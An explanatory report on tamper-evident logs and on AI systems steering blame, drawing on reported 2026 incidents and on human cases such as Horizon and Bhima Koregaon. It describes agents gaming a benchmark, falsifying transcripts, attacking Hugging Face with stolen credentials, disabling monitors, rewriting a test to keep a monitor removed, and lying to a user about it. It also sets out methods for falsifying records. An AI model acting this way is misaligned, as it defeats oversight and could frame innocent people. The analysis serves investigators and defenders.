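# Tamper-evident logs and independent evidence when an AI system may be steering the blame

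## How blame can be steered, and what a record has to withstand

Steered attribution means deliberately shaping evidence, or its analysis, so that investigators blame the wrong party. An AI system that acts against its operators would have a reason to do this, and it may also have the means if it works inside their computers. In a hypothetical case, a company's logs show that an engineer's account copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it) to an outside server. The engineer denies doing it. Either she did it, or another person or an AI system used her account.

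The last of these would have sounded desperate not long ago, but the recent behavior of AI agents makes the engineer's denial worth checking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on health broke into an Australian government website, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents affected dozens of third parties. Agents have also tampered with records, falsifying parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These falsifications were all small in scale and fall some way short of framing a colleague.

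### Basic terms

A log is a computer's running record of notable events, such as logins, file reads and connections to other machines. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that match it. According to *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a hash chain. Anyone who edits an old entry breaks its link to the next one and has to rewrite every later entry to hide the break. A log is tamper-evident when a check like this can detect later changes. The check does not prevent changes or show that the original entries were true.

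A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from some data and that other people can check with the matching public key. Under NIST's definition, it assures them of where the data came from and that the data have not changed, and it makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. But a signature shows only that the key was used, so a program that obtains an engineer's key can sign as that engineer.

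Administrator access lets someone change almost anything on a machine or network, usually including other people's accounts and the logs. NIST defines *chain of custody* as a process that documents each person who handled a piece of evidence, when, and why. The process starts when somebody collects the evidence, so even perfect custody can't correct a log that was already false.

Attribution means deciding who or what performed an act. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, a 2015 paper on hacking contests, repeats an older observation that technical attribution generally identifies machines, not the person at the keyboard. AI agents (models with tools to act on other systems) add steps between the person and the act. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a chain that runs from a user to an agent, then to an add-on the agent has picked,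 to a tool and to an outside service. A log may record only what executed the last step, and an account name identifies only one link in the chain.

The three explanations can also overlap. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. The engineer may have asked an agent to "back up the project", and the agent may have done more than she intended.

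### Six ways to steer blame

| Method | In the engineer case | Changes an existing entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an event out | The AI system's command to start the copy never enters the log, so the transfer looks like her own work. | No |
| Delete an event | The entry showing that a program on another machine opened her session disappears. | Yes |
| Alter an event | The transfer entry named a service account; now it names hers. | Yes |
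| Invent an event | The log gains an entry for a visit she never made to the outside server. | No |
| Perform a real act under someone else's credentials | The AI system copies the weights with an access token from her session, and every entry is correct. | No |
| Mislead whoever analyses the record | The AI tool that summarises the logs for the security team leads with her login and passes over the other program. | No |

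A hash chain can expose a false entry inserted among older ones, just as it can expose an alteration, because both change the existing record. An entry that was false when first logged is harder to expose, as is an event that was never logged.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the harness of aider, a coding agent. The harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and writes down what happened. They then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. It was working correctly, since it checks whether entries have changed after the harness wrote them, and these had not.

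A record can omit actions even without an adversary. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected those calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a better seal cannot fix this. Suppose that an agent may send an email only with a person's permission, and its operator claims that it always complied. In one possible world, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of its log. The logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both worlds. "Complied" is wrong in the second world and "violated" is wrong in the first,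 so the verdict must be "undecidable". Adding signatures, hash chains or an anchor (a hash of the log lodged at a known time with someone outside the log keeper's control) does not help, since both logs pass every check.

The proof's assumptions matter more here than in the setting Zhao and colleagues have in mind. The model assumes that the audited party may omit an action but never records one it did not take, and that an approval from a signed-in account always comes from the account's holder. Without these assumptions, the impossibility result still holds, because a stronger adversary only adds possible worlds. But the companion result, that a single authenticated action without permission is enough to prove a violation, no longer holds. An accusation needs that kind of inference, and the engineer is disputing the assumptions that justify it.

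Zhao and colleagues give a made-up teaching example that is close to the engineer's situation. A signed, hash-chained log passes its checks and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Finding out who sent it requires another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

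*Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for recording what agents do, lists completeness as a non-goal. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most designs by proposing independent recording points that number the entries on each channel, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This exposes some omissions, but only on channels that pass through a recording point. An agent that uses a channel outside them leaves no gap in the numbering.

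Borrowed credentials are harder still, because the log itself is accurate. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (March 2024) describes an allegation that the Google engineer Linwei Ding let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), though the verdicts are not in themselves a finding about the badge. If the allegation is true, Ding lent his badge willingly, and the door log correctly recorded that it opened the door. The engineer, by contrast, may not know that anything has used her token, but the log looks the same in both cases.

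Human attackers have long misled investigators. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, a 2024 review of work on tracing well-resourced hacking groups, describes false flags, in which a group uses tools and techniques that investigators associate with somebody else. An AI system has further options. Sardianos and colleagues describe "attribution laundering", in which several interchangeable agents divide up an act so that removing any one of them would not have stopped it. An investigator who asks of each agent "would this have happened without it?" gets "yes" every time and may clear them all, which in the engineer case leaves the person whose name is on the account as the remaining suspect.

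Analysts often fail to tell altered records from clean ones. Dai and colleagues gave readers 115 agent records, each with one careful alteration, along with the clean originals, without saying which was which. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The question put to the reader also mattered a good deal, and an investigator who asks only what the agent did hasn't checked whether the record is faithful. When the researchers asked one model outright whether records were faithful, it flagged all 14 that contained an invented sentence, and wrongly doubted 5 of 13 unaltered ones. When they asked it only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's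 own report all 14 times.

### Five levels of adversary

The value of any defence depends on what the adversary controls. The following scale has five levels, and each includes the powers of the lower ones.

Level 1 is control of one account or workload (a single running program or job). A coding agent working under the engineer's account can use any credentials she can reach, and it can probably falsify its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a 2026 comparison of agents with conventional systems, reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. But the agent cannot alter the log of the file server that held the weights.

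At level 2, the agent controls a whole machine. Once it gains administrator access to that file server, it can edit the server's log, run programs in any user's name and set the clock. The company's network equipment still keeps a separate record of the traffic that left the building.

At Level 3, the AI system controls an organisation's administration, including its log servers. It holds the credentials of the company's IT administrators, so it can issue a fresh login in the engineer's name, rewrite the central log and adjust the badge records to place her at her desk. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat an adversary who controls the recording from inside a single trust domain, meaning the systems under one party's control. A defender can at most force the adversary to contradict records that another party keeps.

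Level 4 is control of several organisations, or of their shared suppliers and analysis tools. For example, the company and the owner of the outside server might rent machines from the same cloud provider and use the same AI model to read their logs, while the adversary controls the provider's systems or is itself that model. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why a second organisation's records are valuable. *Who Owns This Agent?*, a 2026 proposal for tracing agents to their owners, recounts that Hugging Face saw the attack, OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, and attribution came only when the two investigations connected. A level 4 adversary could alter both organisations' records before that happened.

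Level 5 adds the channels people use to consult one another. For example, the company's head of security phones the cloud provider to confirm a log entry, and a synthetic voice confirms it.

Items of evidence are independent if no single failure, credential, supplier or adversary could have falsified them together, so their independence also depends on the adversary's level. The engineer's laptop log and the door-badge log are independent against a level 1 adversary, but they count as one source against a level 3 adversary, which could falsify both.

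### Two errors

An organisation deciding whether to blame the engineer can punish an innocent person or excuse a guilty one who says "the AI did it". If it punishes an innocent person, the real cause continues, probably with less scrutiny because everybody believes the matter is closed.

Companies have already tried a version of that excuse. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes how Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and made the airline pay. Both sides agreed on what the chatbot had said, and they argued over who was responsible for it. In the engineer's case, the dispute is over who copied the weights. If an AI system did copy them without her knowledge, "the AI did it" is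 a complete defence for her, though not necessarily for her employer.

Her employer may not be a neutral judge of that, either. On 1 October 2026 two US senators announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability under the act when those agents hack something. Such a company would have some reason to prefer a finding that a person was responsible.

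Defences that reduce one error increase the other. A company that acts on account logs alone will catch more thieves, but it will also dismiss more people whose credentials were used by something else. If it insists on evidence that no AI system could have touched, almost nothing qualifies at levels 4 and 5, and anyone with an agent on her laptop can blame the agent. She could even plant traces to support that claim. Dickinson Wright mention that researchers tied an attack on the software registry RubyGems to OpenAI's agents partly through packages with "oai" in their names, but a human attacker could use such names too.

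Tamper-evidence makes it harder for a guilty engineer to claim that somebody edited the log. It also makes an innocent engineer look guiltier if an AI system acted with her token, because the company can prove that nobody has changed the entries with her name on them.

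## What AI systems have done to the records of their own actions

The best-documented case of AI agents falsifying records occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI has since disclosed two smaller cases from October 2026 in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them.

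### The Hugging Face incident

The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible.

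From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work in isolation. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

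The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read each transcript (the record of what an agent did) to check that the agent had obtained the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how this scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags.

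These agents falsified transcripts because they expected the transcripts to be read, which weakens the hope that reading transcripts will keep agents honest.

### Falsified transcripts

An agent that had already seen the computed flag had to invent evidence of a legitimate success and also remove evidence of how it had really succeeded, because the flag's first appearance in its transcript would give it away. The agents made progress on inventing evidence, but METR found no case in which they managed to remove any.

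The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works). At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. One agent, which coordinated much of the work on the board, gave other agents assignments, more than 15% of which were devoted to this tampering. At least 96 transcripts (7%) had falsified parts, and in each one the agent had tampered with its tool calls.

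A transcript normally shows both the command a model issues in a tool call and the result. On 9 July, the agents learned to place false text in front of a genuine result. Early on 11 July, they could suppress the genuine result and show only the false one, and later that morning an agent displayed one command while running another. At least a dozen agents worked on these methods, and nearly a hundred reproduced them, often from instructions posted on the board.

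The falsifications that METR detected were obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the result "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for transcripts in which an agent had used the method to fake a longer chain of events and found none. An agent also had to prepare for the method with steps that its transcript recorded, so a reader could find the point at which to stop trusting the transcript, but only if they had all of it rather than just the later part.

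Removing evidence was harder because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately from the log files in the agents' workspaces. Many agents edited or deleted those log files, but this had no effect on the transcripts. The agents often realised this. One noted that the files it could reach were "not source of truth", and others deleted their log files anyway in case it helped.

Some of these agents had taken over the virtual machine they ran on, which makes them level 2 adversaries on the scale used here. Keeping the transcript elsewhere seems to have protected existing entries, but new entries could still be false because the results came from a machine the agent controlled. Dai and colleagues had shown the same weakness in a hash chain by making the recording software produce false entries.

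A few agents also considered forcing their workspaces to reset, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that any agent managed this on purpose. Resets that the agents didn't cause removed an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board. An investigator would therefore be wrong to treat every gap in an agent's record as tampering.

### How far the findings reach

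The share of all the agents OpenAI launched that falsified their records is unknown and probably much lower than 7%, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the message board where the methods spread. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its consumer product. The test measured break-ins, though, and the same software and instructions may affect transcript falsification differently.

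A more important limit is that the agents were trying to fool a machine. In the cases METR saw, whenever an agent gave a reason for manipulating its transcript, it cited the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. Even the clearest examples of hiding from people were fairly weak, such as a hostile code change submitted to Hugging Face under the label "CI diagnostics".

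There is some evidence of restraint towards people. One agent had found a way to send email from somebody else's system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked on the message board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. This is weak evidence, because it is a single episode among agents that were attacking a company. Still, it counts against assuming that an agent willing to deceive a scorer will deceive a person just as readily.

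METR's investigators could count only the tampering they could see. Better falsifications would be harder to spot, and even the crude ones took a while to find. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators came across them in follow-up work on their third visit to OpenAI, and only then searched specifically for tampering. They also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

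The agents' written reasoning helped the investigators a lot, because the agents usually stated plainly what they were trying to do. The investigators found no sign that agents had manipulated that reasoning to fool the scorer. But one agent seems to have suspected that nobody logged its thoughts, and an agent that expected people to read its reasoning might be less frank.

The investigation's finding that no agent edited past entries covers events only up to 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its research machines, along with credentials for the services that store secrets and manage identities. That access comes close to level 3, at which an adversary could rewrite other people's records as well as its own.

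OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. METR agrees about the human reviewers but reports that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts it was reading.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log from the one it gave the investigators. Or OpenAI may mean that nobody changed an entry after the system recorded it, in which case the log could still contain results that were false when recorded. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before they published their own, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the difference remains unexplained.

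### Acting under other people's names

In the engineer case, the account name in the log may belong to someone who did nothing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident created records like this. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. Another agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material to download a large private file from a user's account. An investigator who looked only at account names would have had reason to investigate the users first.

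The agents appear to have chosen these accounts for the access they gave. METR describes an agent that picked one stolen token over another because the account behind it looked more established, which made a request for data more likely to succeed. There is no indication that the agent wanted the account holder to take the blame, but an account holder who was accused would be in much the same position whether or not it did.

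Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single login to the package store by design, so even a genuine login could not by itself show which agent had used it. OpenAI stopped giving the login to new workloads in early July, after agents had used it to obtain administrator rights.

The agents themselves then had trouble telling who had posted what, because anyone could post on the message board under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it had not intended. Other agents began to sign their messages, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published public keys and signed a total of 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not who that was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

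### The monitoring cases of October 2026

OpenAI's two October cases arose in ordinary engineering work and concern software that monitors whether agents are acting against people's wishes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from feedback that employees had posted in Slack. The researcher had told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. When the monitor stalled, the agent decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off, and the subagent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher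 only that it had sent no messages.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the other case to 6 October. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to move a program to a new setup by copying an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents then took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so the test would fail if anyone put it back. When the user later asked the Astra agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

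The innocent explanation is that both agents followed instructions too literally. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring.

An agent can produce a false record by following its task literally. OpenAI's report on the July incident describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a test website and make the post's "updated" time show a certain date. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time, which produced a false timestamp. The training process rewarded it for this.

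This reading fits the Slack case fairly well. The agent had a real instruction that it could interpret too broadly, and if it had wanted to hide something, it probably wouldn't have left the monitor to record its findings. However, the agent had already reached the sensible interpretation before abandoning it.

The Astra case fits less well. Copying an example too closely could explain why the agents removed the monitor, but the agent itself had loosened the instruction that should have stopped them. The instructions also didn't call for a false answer to a direct question. The agent may have misreported its work by mistake, as models sometimes do, but its answer would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

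OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It plans to run paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. The results may be hard to interpret if a model behaves differently when tested. According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI conceded in its documentation for Astra that if the model covertly held back its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

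Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI already required a second model to review its internal coding agents' work, and expected this reviewer to block attempts to bypass security measures. It has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. Help Net Security also reports several cases in which a monitored agent launched other programs with monitoring turned off. If something similar happened at the engineer's company, the program that copied the weights might have left no monitoring record, and her account name could be the most prominent remaining evidence.

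### From tampering to framing

The investigators and OpenAI have documented that agents falsified parts of their own transcripts and acted through other people's accounts, and that one agent gave a person a false answer about what it had done. None of the agents described here is known to have tried to make a named person take the blame, so the idea that an agent might combine these abilities to frame somebody is an inference.

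The reason to take the inference seriously is how the July agents chose what to falsify. They expected a scorer to read the record and ask how they had obtained a flag, so they tried to supply a suitable answer. An agent that expects investigators to ask who copied a model's weights would have a similar reason to supply a name.

The July agents' falsifications may not show that an AI system would frame a colleague. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Whether training would ever reward incriminating a colleague is much less clear. A false accusation would also have to hold up when people who know the suspect examine it and question her, whereas the agents' falsifications never got past anything stricter than crude tests.

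The lack of known cases is only limited evidence that none have occurred. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies mostly on public reports, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's documentation of its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Its compilers warn that they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch. If an AI system successfully framed an employee, the company would fail to catch it because it would have recorded the incident as the employee's misconduct.

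## People blamed on false digital records, and how the truth came out

Institutions have punished people because of false digital records even when no AI system was involved. At the British Post Office, faulty accounting software produced the false entries. In India and Turkey, somebody appears to have forged the evidence, and in 2018 hackers disguised their malware as another country's work. How outsiders exposed these records suggests what an engineer would need if she were accused based on her company's logs.

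### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that the state-owned Post Office installed in its branches from the late 1990s. Fujitsu built and ran it. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who manage the branches, had to make up the difference when a branch held less cash than Horizon showed. If they couldn't explain the shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted them.

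According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996. An increase like this could mean that Horizon revealed thefts the old accounts had missed, or that it recorded losses that never happened.

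At least some of the time, Horizon was recording losses that hadn't happened. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze, the sub-postmaster pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 with each press, creating an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

The Post Office also said for years that nobody could change a branch's accounts from outside without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. But Fujitsu's engineers could add transactions remotely, and some of these would look as if they came from the branch. The engineer in the running example faces the same problem, since actions recorded under her account name may not be hers.

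The Post Office had an interest in believing the record. It was usually the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case, and doubting the record would have meant doubting the system its whole business ran on. It also failed to disclose known bugs to defendants. The helpline told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble, so to each of them the problem looked like their own failure.

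That changed when people compared their experiences. Computer Weekly told the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, as it recalls in *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and a campaign group formed that year. The Post Office later hired an outside forensic firm, Second Sight, and sacked it in 2015. The Post Office then spent more than £100 million fighting the sub-postmasters in court.

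The decisive evidence came from Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the claimants obtained in a group action led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, and from a former Fujitsu engineer who testified about remote access. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024.

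Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some people who had stolen. Sorting the guilty from the innocent case by case would have taken years, and the main evidence against all of them was unreliable. A false record can therefore lead courts to convict innocent people, and can also result in guilty people being cleared once it is discredited.

Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which came on floppy disks and also had faults. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the government had agreed to compensate the people affected, but that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction.

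### The presumption that computers work

English law gave sub-postmasters little help in challenging Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

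The presumption is rebuttable. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked. But a defendant would normally need the system's error records to show a possible fault, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held those records.

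It is hard to say how many Horizon convictions the presumption caused. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that apparently nobody invoked it in those cases, but argues that the attitude behind the rule affected them anyway. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the evidence against them.

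Reform has been slow. The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025 and was still promising a summary of the replies in September 2026. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for IT, replied that the presumption was becoming unfit for use, and the lawyer Stephen Mason called for a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The judge who tried the Horizon case saw no simple replacement for the presumption.

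Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti tried in February to bring section 69 back. She withdrew her amendment, and ministers turned to the rules of criminal procedure instead. In a March debate, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, peers objected that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

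The argument for keeping the presumption is mostly practical. In April 2024 the previous government said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could hold up prosecutions. Kidron answered, in Parallel Parliament's record of her speeches, that evidence this common should not be above the law. Both have a point. Proving that every phone and breathalyser works would greatly burden the courts, but the prosecution can usually check a system much more easily than the defendant can.

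The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, preferred a narrower change. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record members discussing the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, and approving amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places these amendments under Part 20, on hearsay, and describes them as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change Part 20, so the presumption appears to have survived intact into late 2026.

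Even the broader reform that the government first had in mind might not help the engineer. It would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not what a device merely records, such as emails, text messages and photographs. A forged letter on a laptop would probably fall outside it, and lawyers could argue either way about an access log. The presumption also concerns only whether the computer was working properly. A laptop can store a forged letter, and a server can log the use of a stolen token, without any malfunction.

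### The Bhima Koregaon prosecutions

Planted letters are central to the Bhima Koregaon prosecutions in India, named after a village where violence broke out in January 2018. On 17 April 2018, Pune police seized the laptop of Rona Wilson, an activist in Delhi, and used ten letters from it as their primary evidence. In one letter, according to Maktoob Media's *Bhima Koregaon; evidence was planted in Rona Wilson’s laptop*, the writer asks a Maoist militant to assassinate the prime minister. Wilson and 15 others, including lawyers, academics and artists, went to prison on charges of conspiring against the state.

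The letters looked like strong evidence because they were on Wilson's own computer. The courts could also keep the accused in prison for years without testing that evidence. India's anti-terrorism law bars bail where an accusation appears true on its face, so the letters counted heavily against Wilson at the bail stage even though nobody had proved that he wrote them.

In July 2020 Wilson's defence engaged Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm, which examined a copy of the laptop's disk. The Tribune's *Evidence planted in Bhima Koregaon accused Rona Wilson's computer* (2021) reports Arsenal's conclusion that an intruder had controlled the laptop for more than 22 months before the raid. Wilson had opened what looked like a Dropbox link in an email, which installed NetWire, a program that lets an outsider operate a computer remotely.

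NetWire kept logs of what Wilson typed and which websites he visited. Arsenal wrote tools to find and decrypt these logs. According to The Wire, it recovered all or part of the logs for 57 days, the last being the day police took the laptop. Arsenal also found messages between the laptop and the intruder's server in data left over from hibernation, when Windows copies the contents of memory to disk before shutting down.

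Arsenal used these traces to reconstruct some of the planting almost minute by minute. Its second report identified 22 more planted files. Scroll.in's *In Bhima Koregaon case new forensic report shows how hacker planted key files* describes a session on 11 January 2018 in which NetWire started at 5.04 pm and the intruder unpacked three files between 5.10 and 5.12. Shreegireesh Jalihal of The Reporters' Collective reports that nobody using the laptop directly had ever created or opened the 22 files. Arsenal also found that some of the original letters came from a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one Wilson had.

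Arsenal was working for the defence, so its findings needed checking. The Washington Post asked three outside experts to review the first report, and they considered its conclusions valid. Arsenal then found NetWire on the laptop of another defendant, the lawyer Surendra Gadling, and traced it to an email from February 2016, according to The Register (2021). The security company SentinelOne studied the hackers separately. It found that they had many victims unconnected with the case and were still active in 2022, according to *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?* in the Times of India.

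India's National Investigation Agency, which took over the case, rejected Arsenal's finding as a "distortion of facts", according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect’s laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. One of its officials said that nothing in a report from the state forensic laboratory in Pune suggested planting or a compromised laptop, according to NewsClick's *Bhima Koregaon*. That report rebuts Arsenal only if the laboratory looked for the same traces. If the laboratory confirmed that the letters were on the disk but didn't search for NetWire's logs, its report could be accurate and still miss the intruder.

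Nobody has proved in court who the intruder was. Wired reported in 2022 that researchers had linked recovery details on several defendants' hacked email accounts to a Pune police official. If that link is right, the defendants had even more reason to want experts from outside the investigation.

The Bombay High Court granted Wilson bail in January 2025 because he had spent more than six years in prison and his trial had still not begun. No court had yet decided whether the files were genuine. Another defendant, the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, had died in custody in July 2021. Arsenal later reported that an intruder had planted files on his computer too and tried to remove the traces the night before police seized it.

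### The Sledgehammer trial

The forgers in Turkey's Sledgehammer case made new documents look old. In January 2010 the newspaper Taraf published what it said were plans from 2003 for a military coup. An anonymous source had supplied the files on CDs, and their metadata (details that software stores with a file, such as its author and date) pointed to serving officers and to dates in 2002 and 2003. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers and sentenced three retired commanders to 20 years each.

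The story was plausible because the Turkish army had overthrown governments before. Along with the coup plans, prosecutors had received genuine recordings of a seminar that officers held in March 2003. Police then found more copies of the plans when they searched a naval base in December 2010. These seemed to confirm the first set, although the same forger could have supplied both.

The plans contained references to things that did not exist in 2003. Pınar Doğan and Dani Rodrik, two Harvard economists who are the lead defendant's daughter and son-in-law, publicised the fact that some organisations and companies appeared under names they took only years later. In 2012 Arsenal, this time working for the Sledgehammer defendants, found references in the files to Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft released with Office 2007.

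Supporters of the prosecution suggested that the plotters might have updated their plans after 2003. This could explain a new company name, but not how the updates got onto discs with a last-written date of March 2003. A computer takes these dates from its clock, which anyone who controls the machine can set. One of OpenAI's agents did this when it needed a false timestamp.

The court convicted the officers even though many of the anachronisms had been public well before the verdict. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in June 2014 that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, partly because of how the judges had treated the digital evidence. The retrial court acquitted all 236 defendants in March 2015. Turkish prosecutors have since blamed the forgery on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen in the police and judiciary, which his movement denies.

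### Olympic Destroyer

Analysts exposed the false clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware within about a month. It struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, and disrupted the Games' website and the stadium's wifi. Some security researchers soon noticed similarities to the tools of Lazarus, a hacking group tied to North Korea, while others saw resemblances to Chinese malware.

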